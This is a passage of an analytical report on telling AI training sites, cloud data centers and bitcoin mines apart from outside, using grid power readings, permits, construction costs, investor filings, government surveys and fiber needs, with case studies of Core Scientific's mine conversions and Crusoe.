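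*Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) sets out an ERCOT proposal to limit repeated swings to 10 MW within any five seconds. The hypothetical 35 MW swing at Abilene would have to shrink by about 70%, and swings of 12% at a 1 GW campus by more than 90%. Operators can smooth these swings with batteries or capacitors, and Nvidia has added controls to its GB200 systems that limit how quickly their power draw changes and how far it can fall.

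Partial smoothing may have little effect on detection. When Kimpson and colleagues removed half of the swing around the training frequency, detection fell by at most two percentage points. When they removed at least 90% near one cycle per second, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. A rule like ERCOT's could therefore make the biggest training runs the hardest to detect, even if nobody was trying to hide them.

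If a large battery between the grid and the computing halls smooths the load, the grid meter may show a flat line while the cycle is still clear on the other side. A second meter between the battery and the chips would show the cycle, as would one on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. Batteries inside the racks would require meters much closer to the chips.

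### Who can get the readings

Operators rarely publish their load profiles, so the best records belong to utilities and grid operators. Rosenberg and colleagues got the readings for their 54 sites from ERCOT, and they warn that other researchers may not be able to get similar data. Sierra Club's *Large Loads in Texas* (2026) reports that bitcoin mines have to register with the state, but that officials have treated much of the information as trade secrets.

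Grid operators don't always know what they are supplying either. Butler's breakdown of large loads lists 3,700 MW of cryptocurrency mining and 1,400 MW of data centers, but also almost 24,000 MW of demand at city-owned and cooperative utilities that ERCOT couldn't classify. Much of that is presumably homes and ordinary businesses. ERCOT has since started to ask more directly, with a survey form that requests each large load's type and coordinates (ERCOT, 2025).

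Faster meters are also coming, mainly to protect the grid. Zhang and Rose say ERCOT may need more than 30 readings a second to see the oscillations that concern it, far more than the training detector needs. In Missouri, the utility Evergy now requires high-speed monitoring devices at large customers' sites (Eubanks 2025, *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E.*). Voluntary national guidance also calls for better monitoring, with binding standards to follow (Henry 2026, *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*).

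These rules won't necessarily show which sites train AI, because the draft definition of a "computational load" in a presentation from ERCOT (2026) covers AI training, cloud services and cryptocurrency mining together. Grid companies could soon have readings frequent enough to detect training, but they would collect them for engineering studies, and outsiders would still need permission to use them.

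A grid meter also doesn't measure power that a site generates for itself. Abilene's first electricity came from gas generation on the campus, so its early load would not have appeared in the grid's records.

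## What permits, company filings and fiber routes reveal

Operators and grid companies rarely share electricity readings, but many of the documents that site owners file before building are public. Epoch AI searches local governments' online databases for air, water and building permits, and also uses tax agreements and company statements. Some of these documents give only a site's size, while others name the kind of work done there.

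Chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. A known owner may still have dozens of sites. Small sites are the hardest to trace because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

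### Permits and building records

A data center in the United States normally needs an air permit because its diesel generators pollute. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites, and that companies change their plans after filing.

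A permit for dozens of generators, like rows of them in a photograph, is good evidence that a site isn't a bitcoin mine, but it doesn't distinguish an AI cluster from a conventional cloud site. Not finding a permit is weak evidence, because the site could be a mine, an AI campus without generators, or an ordinary data center in a county that doesn't put its files online.

Gas turbines need an air permit too, but a turbine permit alone isn't evidence that a site is not a mine, because some mines also generate their own power. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) cites a draft New York State report on 11 mining companies that together use about 7.7 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. They generate 1.6 TWh of it, about a fifth, at the mines.

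A permit application is often more useful than the permit, since it may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Tax agreements can also show what a site is for. Epoch AI found one for a data center that Crusoe is building at Goodnight, Texas.

Building registrations come closest to stating what a site is for. In Texas, owners register most commercial projects costing $50,000 or more with the state for an accessibility review, and each entry gives the address, the estimated cost and a short description of the work. One entry covers the Denton campus of Core Scientific, a bitcoin mining company that now mainly hosts AI chips. But the applicant writes the description, and "data center" could mean an AI training cluster, a cloud site or a bitcoin mine.

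### What a megawatt costs to build

Construction cost is a better guide to a site's use than the name on a permit or filing, because AI halls cost far more than bitcoin mines of the same power capacity. Epoch AI estimates $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power for buildings, land and utility works, plus $26 billion for servers and networks.

Miners have generally built their sites for less than $1 million per megawatt, excluding the machines. At an assumed $3,000 per 3.5 kW machine, filling one megawatt adds about $860,000. A complete mine would then cost less than $2 million per megawatt, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's figure of $38 million for an AI site.

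The gap has to be this large because mining earns too little to justify higher construction costs. At the 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that a 2022-era machine earned in December 2025, one megawatt running all year brings in about $675,000. Electricity at the August 2025 Texas average of $34 per MWh would cost $298,000, leaving $377,000. A miner who spent $12 million per megawatt on construction would need 32 years to earn it back, without counting the cost of machines or staff.

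AI hosting brings in more revenue. Core Scientific (2026) reported in July that customers were paying for 437 MW, worth about $635 million a year, or $1.45 million per megawatt. At that rate, about eight years of revenue would cover construction at $12 million per megawatt, and some of the company's contracts run for 15 years.

A site with a declared cost of $10 million per megawatt is therefore very unlikely to be a bitcoin mine. A low figure is weaker evidence that a site is a mine, because a permit may cover only the shell of a building or the first of several stages. An analyst also has to check whether the figure includes chips, which the tenant usually buys separately. Analysts can't use construction cost to tell AI sites from cloud sites, since conventional data centers also commonly cost around $10 million per megawatt to build.

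### Laws that treat mining separately

Some tax and zoning rules make an owner declare whether a site is a mine. Kentucky, for example, exempted electricity for commercial cryptocurrency mining from sales tax in 2021 and has a separate tax break for data centers. An owner who claims the mining exemption identifies the site as a mine and has reason to be accurate, since a false claim can bring penalties.

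New York's rules, by contrast, were meant to limit mining. The Congressional Research Service reports that some communities there passed moratoria on new mines, and that in 2022 the state blocked permits for new ones for two years while it studied their environmental effects. The state law applied to mines powered by fossil-fuel plants on site. It would not have covered an AI campus with identical turbines, so whether the state could issue a permit depended on the type of computing.

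Other rules aimed at miners apply regardless of what the machines compute. In 2018 New York regulators let municipal utilities charge a special rate to "high-density-load" customers, with mines as the main example. An AI hall has about the same power density as a mine, so a customer paying such a rate could be operating either.

Owners can also have an incentive to describe their sites using whichever legal label costs them less. A mine that qualifies as a data center in one state may have to register as a mine in another, so an analyst should read the state's definition before relying on the label.

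### Reading megawatts in a hosting company's filings

Listed companies have to report their results to investors, so their filings are among the best sources on sites that host AI chips. However, hosting companies count megawatts in several ways, and the headline figure is often the largest. Core Scientific's figures, for example, differ widely.

| Term | What it measures | Core Scientific's figure |
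|---|---|---|
| Gross | Power for the whole site, including cooling and losses | About 430 MW at a planned site in Hunt County, Texas |
| Leasable | Power the company can rent to customers | About 285 MW at the same site |
| Contracted or leased | Power that customers have signed for, built or not | About 1,100 MW in July 2026 |
| Energized | Power the company has delivered to finished space | About 350 MW in early March 2026 |
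| Billing or billable | Power that customers are paying for | Nearly 200 MW in early March 2026, 395 MW at the end of June |

Gross power at the Hunt County site is 1.5 times leasable power, based on figures in MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That is slightly higher than the ratio of 1.4 implied by Epoch AI's default peak PUE.

Contracted power can be years ahead of construction. In its fourth-quarter results for 2025, Core Scientific said it was on track to deliver about 590 MW by early 2027 to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. It had energized about 350 MW of that. Most of the rest of its 1,100 MW of contracted power comes from a newer deal with the chipmaker AMD for about 530 MW at five sites. The "up to 2.5 GW" of leasable capacity in the same announcement is only what the partnership could eventually support.

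"Energized" power is the easiest term to misread, because it sounds as if the computers are already on. MarketBeat reports that Core Scientific's managers said it means power has been delivered and billing should generally start within 90 days. In early March, the company had energized about 150 MW more than customers were paying for. Counting that 150 MW as working chips would add about 186,000 H100-equivalents too early, assuming Abilene's ratio of computing to IT power.

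The company has since switched to reporting megawatts once it starts billing for them. By the third quarter of 2026 it was billing for 485 MW, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Of these measures, billed megawatts give the best estimate of how much computing is running, though a customer may pay for a hall before filling it with chips.

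Filings can also show how a company divides its electricity between mining and AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific spent $35.1 million on power for hosting customers and $20.2 million for mining. Mining therefore took 37% of the electricity bill, down from 91% a year earlier, but brought in only 17% of revenue, so revenue alone would overstate the company's shift away from mining. These shares only approximate energy use, because electricity prices differ between sites, and they don't show what each site is used for.

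None of these measures distinguishes training from inference. Core Scientific describes its customers' work only as "artificial intelligence-related," and the customers decide what to run.

### The official list of mines

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) built its list of cryptocurrency mines mostly from public documents. For *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), its analysts searched trade publications, company reports and news articles. They also used letters that mining companies had written to members of Congress who had asked about the companies' electricity use.

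The agency's analysts found 137 mines but could establish the maximum power of only 101. Those 101 total 10,275 MW, or about 102 MW each. If the other 36 were as large, all 137 would total almost 14,000 MW. The actual total is probably lower, because large mines are more likely to publish their capacity. The agency had both a location and a capacity for only 52 sites.

As a check, EIA assumed that the 101 mines ran at 80% of capacity, which gave about 70 TWh a year. A separate estimate, based on the worldwide bitcoin network and the American share of it, gave 25 to 91 TWh. The two estimates agree only loosely, and the second used the American share from January 2022. The list of mines is also nearly three years old, and EIA notes that miners move their machines in search of cheaper power.

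EIA also found evidence in the reports that power plants file each year. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply from 2021, after miners moved in, and a growing share of the power was used on site. Such a change shows that a large new customer has arrived at the plant, but the analysts still needed news articles and company reports to identify the customer as a miner.

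In January 2024 EIA got emergency approval for a mandatory monthly survey of miners, which should have replaced this detective work. The form warned that companies could be fined for not replying. Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued, arguing that the emergency procedure broke the law on government paperwork and that some questions asked for trade secrets. A federal judge in Texas blocked the survey, as Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage* recounts. EIA withdrew it on March 1 and, according to Utility Dive, agreed to destroy any data it had collected.

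The agency planned to try again through the normal procedure, with time for public comment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency hadn't done so as of April 2026 and had turned its attention to data centers. In March, EIA (2026) launched voluntary trial surveys in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies with data centers. In a letter to two senators, EIA said the trials include a question about what type of data center each site is, which could help distinguish AI sites from cloud sites.

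On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual national survey of data centers with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, to start in 2027. The proposal doesn't list the questions. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) says the agency expects about 1,400 replies and would publish only combined figures. The survey could therefore show how much power data centers use without helping anyone identify a particular site.

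The proposed definition may not cover bitcoin mines. It includes buildings, or marked-off parts of them, that house servers, storage and network equipment, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Mining machines don't clearly fit any of these categories. The same article reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring EIA to add computing sites to an existing survey form, and that federal regulators have approved a register of customers using 50 MW or more. A register based on size will include all three kinds of site, so it will help tell them apart only if it also records the type.

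For now, official statistics mostly separate mining from other computing. The federal estimate of 176 TWh for American data centers in 2023 excludes cryptocurrency mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). Including it would add between 14% and 52%, based on EIA's range. In December 2025, ERCOT was tracking requests to connect about 226,000 MW of large loads in Texas, 73% for data centers and 9% for mines, though many of those projects may never be built.

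### How much fiber each kind of site needs

The fiber cables leaving a site may indicate its use, because a bitcoin mine needs very little bandwidth. Each machine receives short instructions about which puzzle to work on and sends back short results. If each machine receives 2 kilobytes every 30 seconds and returns 200 bytes every 10 seconds, the 29,000 machines in a 100 MW mine would need about 20 megabits per second in total, which an ordinary home connection can supply.

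Network delay hardly matters to a mine either. About every ten minutes, a miner somewhere solves the puzzle, and all the others waste effort until they receive the solution. A satellite link with a 0.6-second delay would waste only 0.1% of a mine's work.

A cloud region, a group of data centers that serve the same area, needs far more bandwidth. If a 100 MW site has 200,000 servers and each exchanges an average of 50 megabits per second with the outside, the total is 10 terabits per second, 500,000 times as much as the mine. Delay matters too, because the sites in a region often keep copies of the same database, and each change has to wait until another site confirms it. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fiber, so a round trip takes one millisecond between sites 100 km apart and ten between sites 1,000 km apart. A program that makes 100 changes in a row would wait a tenth of a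 second at 100 km and a full second at 1,000 km.

A training campus may need little outside bandwidth if the whole run stays on site. Fifteen trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models learn from) take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. A 10-gigabit line, which many office buildings have, could deliver them in 13 hours. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters might take up 14 terabytes, which the same line could transfer in about three hours. Training on video would need much more data, but most of it could arrive before the run starts.

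AI training can go where power is available. Hjembo (2026) argues in *AI's Impact on Data Center Deployments and Operations* that training suits remote markets, while inference has to be near users and major network hubs. The claim about inference is probably right for services that must respond almost instantly, but less so for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer, since moving it 2,000 km farther away adds about 20 milliseconds. Remoteness doesn't distinguish training from mining either, because miners also look for cheap power far from cities.

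The needs change if two campuses work on the same training run, because they have to combine their results at every step. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that means sending 2 terabytes in each direction. Spread over a 20-second step, the exchange needs 0.8 terabits per second. If the chips have to wait for it and the operator wants it finished in two seconds, it needs 8.

| For a site of about 100 MW | Outside bandwidth | Delay it can accept |
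|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | About 20 megabits per second | About a second |
| Site in a cloud region | About 10 terabits per second | A few milliseconds to its partner sites, tens of milliseconds to users |
| Training on one campus | About 10 gigabits per second for text, more for video | Hours |
| Training shared between campuses | About 0.8 to 8 terabits per second | Tens of milliseconds |

The bandwidths are rough estimates based on the assumptions above, and real sites could differ by a factor of ten. Even so, the mine's bandwidth would still be far lower than that of the other sites.

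### Cables between AI campuses

When it described the dedicated network between its AI sites in 2025, Microsoft said it had added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. Like megawatts in a filing, that figure needs careful reading, because fiber miles count every strand in a cable. At 864 strands per cable, 139 miles of cable would be enough to reach 120,000 fiber miles. Route miles, which measure the length of the trench, better show how far a network extends.

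Builders can't easily hide a new long-distance fiber route. A cable along a highway needs permission from the agency that owns the road, and crossing a river or public land usually takes further permits. The applications include maps, so an analyst can follow the route from one county to the next. Long routes also need equipment huts about every 80 km to strengthen the signal, and these may need building permits too. If a new cable runs directly between two known AI campuses, its owner probably wants the two sites to share computing work.

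Carriers, the companies that own most long-distance cables, often announce big contracts to impress investors. In August 2024 Lumen, an American carrier, announced $5 billion in new business, which it attributed to demand for AI connectivity. But that total doesn't show which sites the cables connect. Permits show the route but often name only the carrier, whose customer may be a cloud company, a phone company or several at once. A carrier that can pull new cable through existing underground pipes may not need a new permit.

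A high-capacity fiber connection is good evidence that a site is not only a mine, since mining needs only megabits per second and no miner would pay for terabits. But the cable has to serve the site itself. Many industrial areas lie along long-distance fiber routes, which a mine there may not use.

Fiber is much weaker evidence of AI, because a cloud site of the same size may need just as much. Even a direct cable between two campuses could be carrying database copies and backups. Shared training is a more likely use when both campuses are known AI sites far from any city, with few nearby users to serve.

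A lack of fiber makes a cloud region unlikely, but the site could still be a mine or a self-contained training campus. It could also take part in training shared between campuses, because some methods let each campus work alone for hundreds of steps before combining results. Exchanging once every 500 steps would cut the 0.8 terabits per second to 1.6 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business line could carry.

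## Core Scientific's mines rebuilt for AI chips

Core Scientific's conversions are a good test of the signs described so far, because we know what the sites became. The company reports its progress to investors and files plans with local governments, so we can compare those records with images of the buildings.

### The contracts with CoreWeave

On June 3, 2024, Core Scientific (2024) announced 12-year contracts to host about 200 MW of CoreWeave's Nvidia GPUs. Core Scientific would convert several of its mines and move some of their mining machines to other sites. CoreWeave would pay for the work, and Core Scientific expected the AI halls to be running in the first half of 2025.

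According to Weiss (2025), in *CoreWeave’s $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map*, CoreWeave started as a crypto miner in 2016. Core Scientific hosted thousands of its GPUs from 2019 to 2022, so a bitcoin miner's buildings held large numbers of GPUs well before the conversions. Some of those GPUs may have been mining digital currencies other than bitcoin.

CoreWeave soon used its options to rent more capacity. Core Scientific (2024) announced another 70 MW on June 25. Later that year, CoreWeave exercised an option for 120 MW, bringing the total to about 500 MW (Data Center Dynamics, *CoreWeave to secure 120MW from Core Scientific for GPU cloud*). By early 2025 the total was about 590 MW, according to Core Scientific's *Annual Report on Form 10-K*.

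In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion in stock, but the merger fell through. Core Scientific's chief executive, Adam Sullivan, later told investors that the largest cloud companies had refused to negotiate while the agreement was in force, according to MarketBeat's transcript. An analyst quoted by Weiss had suggested another reason for their absence, that companies like Google and Amazon might doubt that miners could turn simple buildings into AI data centers.

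By November 2026 CoreWeave was renting all 485 MW that Core Scientific was billing for. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* that tests were under way on roughly another 100 MW and that hosting brought in 92% of revenue. Sullivan said the company expected to stop mining by the end of the year, but in its written results the company promised only to convert the remaining mines as circumstances allow.

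The first 200 MW were due by mid-2025, but in March 2026 the company was still billing for slightly less than that. An analyst who added the chips to a count on the promised date would have been about nine months early.

Core Scientific was also still mainly a miner at the end of 2025. Its 151,400 or so mining machines would draw roughly 500 MW, compared with about 120 MW of AI hosting in use at Denton, Marble and Austin.

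### Denton, Texas

The Denton mine opened around 2021. On November 15, 2024, Core Scientific registered a construction project there with the state. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) describes the work as "Convert bitcoin mining buildings into data centers," along with a new office building. It lists an area of 478,685 square feet (about 44,500 m²), a cost of $635 million and a completion date of December 29, 2025.

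That wording makes clear whether the site would become a data center but not whether it would hold AI chips, and the entry doesn't name a tenant. The city and the company answered the question about chips at about the same time. Data Center Dynamics (DCD) reported that Core Scientific would spend up to $6.1 billion, lease 78.85 acres from the city near a gas power plant, and have access to 394 MW. Sullivan expected the site to host one of the largest GPU supercomputers in North America.

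Denton's registered cost of $635 million comes to $2.4 million per megawatt for the 262 MW of IT power it had by July 2026. That is more than twice what miners usually spend on construction but only a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for an AI site, so the cost alone could have made Denton look like an expensive mine. The registration probably covered only part of the work. Core Scientific told investors in March 2026 that its five AI projects for CoreWeave, totaling 572 MW, represented more than $5 billion of investment, or about $8.7 million per megawatt.

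The $6.1 billion figure comes to $23 million per megawatt, which is too high for buildings and power equipment alone. It probably includes some of the chips, although Epoch AI's estimate for Denton with all its servers is higher, at $9.9 billion.

The form also doesn't reliably show who was paying. Core Scientific answered "No" when asked whether the tenant was providing the funds, even though CoreWeave had agreed to pay for the conversions in the June contracts. Later contracts may have split the costs differently. Core Scientific (2026) reported $389.2 million of capital spending for the first quarter of 2026, of which CoreWeave funded a third.

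Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) traces the conversion from images, company statements and state records:

| Date | State of the site | IT power for AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Conversion starts | None | State registration |
| May 2025 | First AI capacity in use | 8 MW | Company statement |
| December 2025 | Three buildings at least partly in use | 67 MW | Company statement |
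| February–March 2026 | Three northern buildings and one southern hall in use | 131 MW | Image of February 23, earnings call of March 2 |
| July 2026 | Seven buildings in use, no construction visible | 262 MW | Image and company statement |
| May 2027 (planned) | Eighth building in use | 282 MW | Another state registration |

The February image is a good check on the state of the buildings, and it matches the earnings call a week later on which halls were ready. It is a much weaker check on their power. The company supplied those figures, 90 MW for the northern buildings and 41 MW for the southern hall.

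Denton lacks some of the signs that engineers would predict for an AI campus. Its seven buildings average 37 MW, which is typical of a conventional cloud site and well below the 75–150 MW of new AI designs. An analyst who relied on power per building would have missed the conversion to AI.

Floor area would have been just as misleading. MarketBeat's transcript lists the campus at 400,000 square feet, which works out to about 7 kW of IT power per square meter. An Abilene building has about 2.3 kW per square meter. At that density, Denton would have an estimated 85 MW, a third of the true figure. Denton may keep more of its electrical and cooling equipment outdoors.

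The company also disclosed that in March, about 130 MW at Denton supported more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, so the 262 MW campus probably has around 100,000. Its chief operating officer, Matt Brown, said the northern buildings were running "production GPU workloads," which could mean training, inference or both. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the likely user.

### Marble, North Carolina

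The Marble site was a thread factory before it became a mine, and its conversion to AI hosting began in August 2024. In June 2024, Core Scientific had announced plans to turn 100 MW of mining capacity into 70 MW of AI hosting, but it did not name a site. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026) matches that announcement to Marble.

Local records were more detailed than the company's press release. In December 2024 the plant's manager, Jack Lewis, asked the nearby town of Andrews for a sewer connection and told its board that the plant would become part of one of the world's biggest AI systems. The local newspaper, the Cherokee Scout, also found a demolition permit and site plans with additional generators. Most mines have no generators, so the plans were a good sign of the conversion to AI even without Lewis's remarks.

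Lewis said Marble needed the requested water and sewer connection only for toilets, showers and a kitchen, because an AI site would have many more employees than the mine. The request could easily have been misread as a sign of cooling towers, which often use large amounts of water. The plans included locker rooms with at least 40 lockers. Denton's conversion also came with an estimate of 300 full-time jobs on site. A large increase in staff space may therefore be a useful sign of conversion, though it can't distinguish AI from cloud computing.

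The change of use also mattered legally because Cherokee County's temporary ban on new high-impact industries, imposed in October 2023, covered crypto mines but not AI sites.

Two of Marble's three halls were in service by the end of 2025, with 36 MW and about 15,000 GPUs. In an image from April 17, 2026, the main building and the equipment yard to its south looked almost finished. Epoch AI kept its estimate at 36 MW because Core Scientific hadn't announced any more capacity. On May 6 the company said it had handed over the full 65 MW. An analyst relying on the image alone could have counted the third hall up to three weeks too early.

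### Dalton, Georgia

Core Scientific bought a vacant factory in Dalton in 2018. By 2021 the site was already labeled "DGX-Ready", meaning suitable for Nvidia's AI systems, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026). The company was then known mainly as a miner, so this is another example of how a site's use can be more varied than its owner's reputation suggests.

Core Scientific's AI halls at Dalton are probably new construction, as the company says. One of its investor presentations shows cleared ground in May 2025 where the first AI hall would stand. Epoch AI, however, describes the recent work as a rebuild of the existing data center.

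A satellite image from August 29, 2025 shows the hall with most of its roof but no cooling units or generators, which hadn't arrived yet. A large building without either usually suggests a mine, especially on land owned by a mining company, but the unfinished roof over the entrance was the clue that it was too early to judge.

In February 2026 another image showed all the rows of cooling equipment in place. Epoch AI identified the equipment as air-cooled chillers and estimated the hall's IT power at 28 MW, close to the 30 MW that Core Scientific gave on its March earnings call. Epoch AI had used company statements as well as its cooling model, so the close match isn't an independent test of the model.

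Epoch AI also listed the hall, with about 32,000 H100-equivalents, as operational from February 20, which was too early. On March 2 Brown said the hall had power but engineers were still testing it, and that he expected to hand it over in the second quarter. The cooling equipment correctly showed the type of building, but not whether the chips were running.

The hall was probably in use by mid-July. Core Scientific was then billing for 437 MW in total, and all its CoreWeave halls except Dalton's much larger second phase add up to about 443 MW.

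### Muskogee and Pecos

Core Scientific built its AI hall in Muskogee, Oklahoma, from scratch, although the site is often listed with the converted mines. The hall has 70 MW of leasable power, and the company plans to expand the campus to 1.5 GW of gross power, or about 1 GW leasable, according to Structure Research's *Core Scientific plans 1.5GW expansion in Muskogee, Oklahoma; acquires power contract*. Dalton's AI halls are also new, so only Denton and Marble, with 327 of the 572 MW in these five projects, involved converting existing sites. Core Scientific's record is therefore only partial evidence that miners can convert their buildings.

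Core Scientific is putting up a new building for AI at its bitcoin mine in Pecos, West Texas. In April 2026 the company said it had set the footings for the first AI hall and precast concrete walls were arriving. It was still using the site's 300 MW of grid power for mining, so an image from that month would have shown both a working mine and the beginnings of an AI campus. The company expected the first AI capacity in early 2027.

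A site being converted may also use electricity differently from an ordinary mine. Core Scientific told investors that it keeps mining during conversion to meet existing commitments to buy power. If it has to pay for the power anyway, switching off the machines saves nothing unless it can sell the power back. Such a mine might keep running at power prices that would make others shut down, so shutdowns at high prices, the best electrical sign of mining, would be less reliable during a conversion.

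The financial results fit this explanation. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's own mining took in $21.5 million, enough to cover its $17.9 million electricity bill, but it lost $12.2 million after depreciation, staff and other costs.

### What the company kept and what it replaced

The most valuable part of a mine is its grid connection. When Core Scientific announced the first contracts, it argued that its sites could supply power much sooner than new ones. It could also keep the land and substations, though adding power may require new transformers.

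Some of the buildings were reusable. Marble's AI site has the same floor area as the old factory, about 250,000 square feet, so the company probably kept most of the shell. The old building has a lot of floor space for its power, with 2.8 kW of IT power per square meter compared with about 6.2 kW at Dalton's first new hall. At Denton, the state registration describes the work as renovation, and the planned eighth data hall will go into an existing building of about 2,600 square meters.

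Core Scientific had to demolish much of the rest during the conversions. In 2026 the company admitted that it had kept the value of demolished equipment and other property on its books and added the cost of the demolition, when it should have written both off. The error did not affect revenue, but the demolition shows that conversion involved more than replacing one kind of computer with another.

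The biggest physical change is in cooling, where coolant pipes and outdoor chillers or dry coolers have to replace the fans and wall openings of an air-cooled mine. The outdoor equipment can fill its own yard, as at Marble. Epoch AI labels cooling, backup power and a substation in its satellite view of Denton.

The electrical equipment changes too, because an AI hall with backup power needs switchgear that can move the load between the grid, batteries and generators without interruption. Core Scientific says large transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems can each take 12 to 18 months or more to arrive.

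An NVL72 rack weighs more than a tonne, and a floor designed for shelves of mining machines may not be strong enough to hold it. The new footings inside the Pecos hall avoid that problem.

Fiber influenced which mines Core Scientific converted first. In June 2024, the company considered about 700 of its 1,200 MW of grid power suitable for AI, based on how close the sites were to major cities and fiber lines. By early 2026, it planned to convert every site within three years. A mine that is remote or has a weak fiber connection may therefore still be converted.

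Reusing a building doesn't seem to have saved much time. Marble took about 21 months from the start of conversion to full handover. Dalton's first new hall took about 14 months from cleared ground to probable use, although it has less than half of Marble's power. According to Core Scientific's annual report, a conventional large data center typically takes 18 to 24 months or longer. That range excludes the wait for a grid connection, which a former mine can avoid.

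### Why 100 MW of mining becomes 70 MW of AI hosting

A converted site can run less computing equipment on the same grid connection. The table compares gross power with the power that Core Scientific can lease to customers.

| Site | Gross power | Leasable power | Leasable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble, as announced in June 2024 | 100 MW | 70 MW | 70% |
| Marble, as completed | 117 MW | 65 MW | 56% |
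| Denton, July 2026 | 394 MW | 262 MW | 66% |
| Denton, with the eighth building | 394 MW | 282 MW | 72% |
| Muskogee, first hall | 100 MW | 70 MW | 70% |
| Dalton, after planned expansion | 450 MW | 295 MW | 66% |
| Pecos, existing grid connection | 300 MW | 200 MW | 67% |
| Pecos, full plan | 1,500 MW | 1,000 MW | 67% |

An efficient mine with 100 MW of gross power can run about 96 MW of machines. After conversion, it can lease out about 70 MW for computing equipment, which is 27% less.

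By a rough estimate, most of the difference goes to cooling. On a hot day, an air-cooled chiller removes roughly three watts of heat for each watt of electricity it uses, so removing 70 MW of heat would take about 23 MW. The remaining 7 MW would have to cover pumps, indoor fans, lighting, losses in the transformers and batteries, and some spare capacity.

Muskogee was never a mine, and it also gets 70 MW from 100 MW, so the old buildings are not the main cause. Marble's lower share as completed is harder to explain. The site is connected to two utilities, and some of that capacity may be in reserve or unused.

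The loss is largest in the rated capacity figures, because the grid connection must be sized for the hottest hour of the year with every chip working. In cooler weather the chillers use less power, so the site draws less than its full gross power. New chips that accept warmer coolant could also reduce the loss. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the 1.5 GW planned for Pecos could support 1.25 GW of computing, although chillers may still be needed on the hottest days in West Texas.

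At Denton, mistaking the 394 MW of gross power for IT power would add about 127,000 H100-equivalents that don't exist.

Even after this loss, hosting brings in about $1 million a year per megawatt of grid connection, compared with about $650,000 for a 2022-era mine at December 2025 rates. The mine would have to pay for its electricity out of that $650,000, while hosting customers reimburse Core Scientific for theirs.

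### When an outsider could have known

The table sets the earliest clear evidence at each converted or expanding site against the date when AI capacity came into use.

| Site | Earliest clear evidence | AI capacity in use | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton | State registration and reports of the city's plan, November 2024 | First 8 MW in May 2025 | About 6 months |
| Marble | Newspaper report, demolition permit and site plans, December 2024 | 36 MW by the end of 2025 | Up to a year |
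| Dalton, first hall | Ground clear in May 2025, roof mostly on by August | Probably by July 2026 | About 14 months from cleared ground |
| Pecos | Earnings call, March 2026 | Planned for early 2027 | About a year |

Documents showed what the work at Denton and Marble was for long before the images in Epoch AI's timelines did. The first dated entry for Denton based on an image is from February 2026, nine months after the first AI chips began running there. Someone checking free satellite images of the site might have noticed construction sooner, but would still have needed the documents to know its purpose.

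Images were more useful at Dalton, where the company was constructing a new building. The first hall covers about 4,800 m², or 48 Sentinel-2 pixels, so even free images should have shown the ground being cleared and the roof going on. At Marble, the old shell remained and most of the change happened indoors, so only the equipment yard would have been easy to see from above.

It was harder to know when the chips started running. Core Scientific reports its billed megawatts once a quarter, with occasional updates in between, so a hall can run for weeks before the figures include it.

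## Crusoe and other miners that moved into AI

Core Scientific refitted mining buildings at Denton and Marble, and it is adding an AI hall to a working mine at Pecos. Other mining companies have done the same, and some have built AI campuses on land that never held a mine.

Each route leaves different evidence. A refit barely changes a building's outline, so the best signs are permits and new cooling equipment and generators beside the building. A new AI hall next to a mine is easy to spot during construction, but the site's grid connection and electricity bill then cover both kinds of computing. A campus on new land looks like any other AI campus. Its only link to mining is the company's history, which can mislead an analyst who judges a site by its owner.

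### Crusoe's mines at the oil wells

Oil wells also bring up natural gas, and where no pipeline can take it away, oil companies often burn it in a flare. Crusoe, founded in 2018, put generators and small modular data centers beside the wells and used the gas to mine bitcoin. Exxon Mobil began working with the company in North Dakota in 2021, according to a 2024 CNBC report carried by NBC DFW.

Crusoe (2025) reported that by March 2025 the company had installed more than 425 modules, totaling over 250 megawatts (MW), in seven US states and Argentina. That is about 0.6 MW per module, enough to power roughly 170 mining machines. Even a good satellite search would probably miss mines that small.

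Crusoe says it later expanded from mining to running AI on GPU clusters, which became its cloud business. It doesn't say how many of those GPUs ran at the wells. A 0.6 MW module could hold about three modern AI racks after allowing for cooling, enough to serve a model to users but far too few for a large training run. Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, told CNBC that AI had been part of the plan since the company's founding, although outsiders knew it almost entirely for mining.

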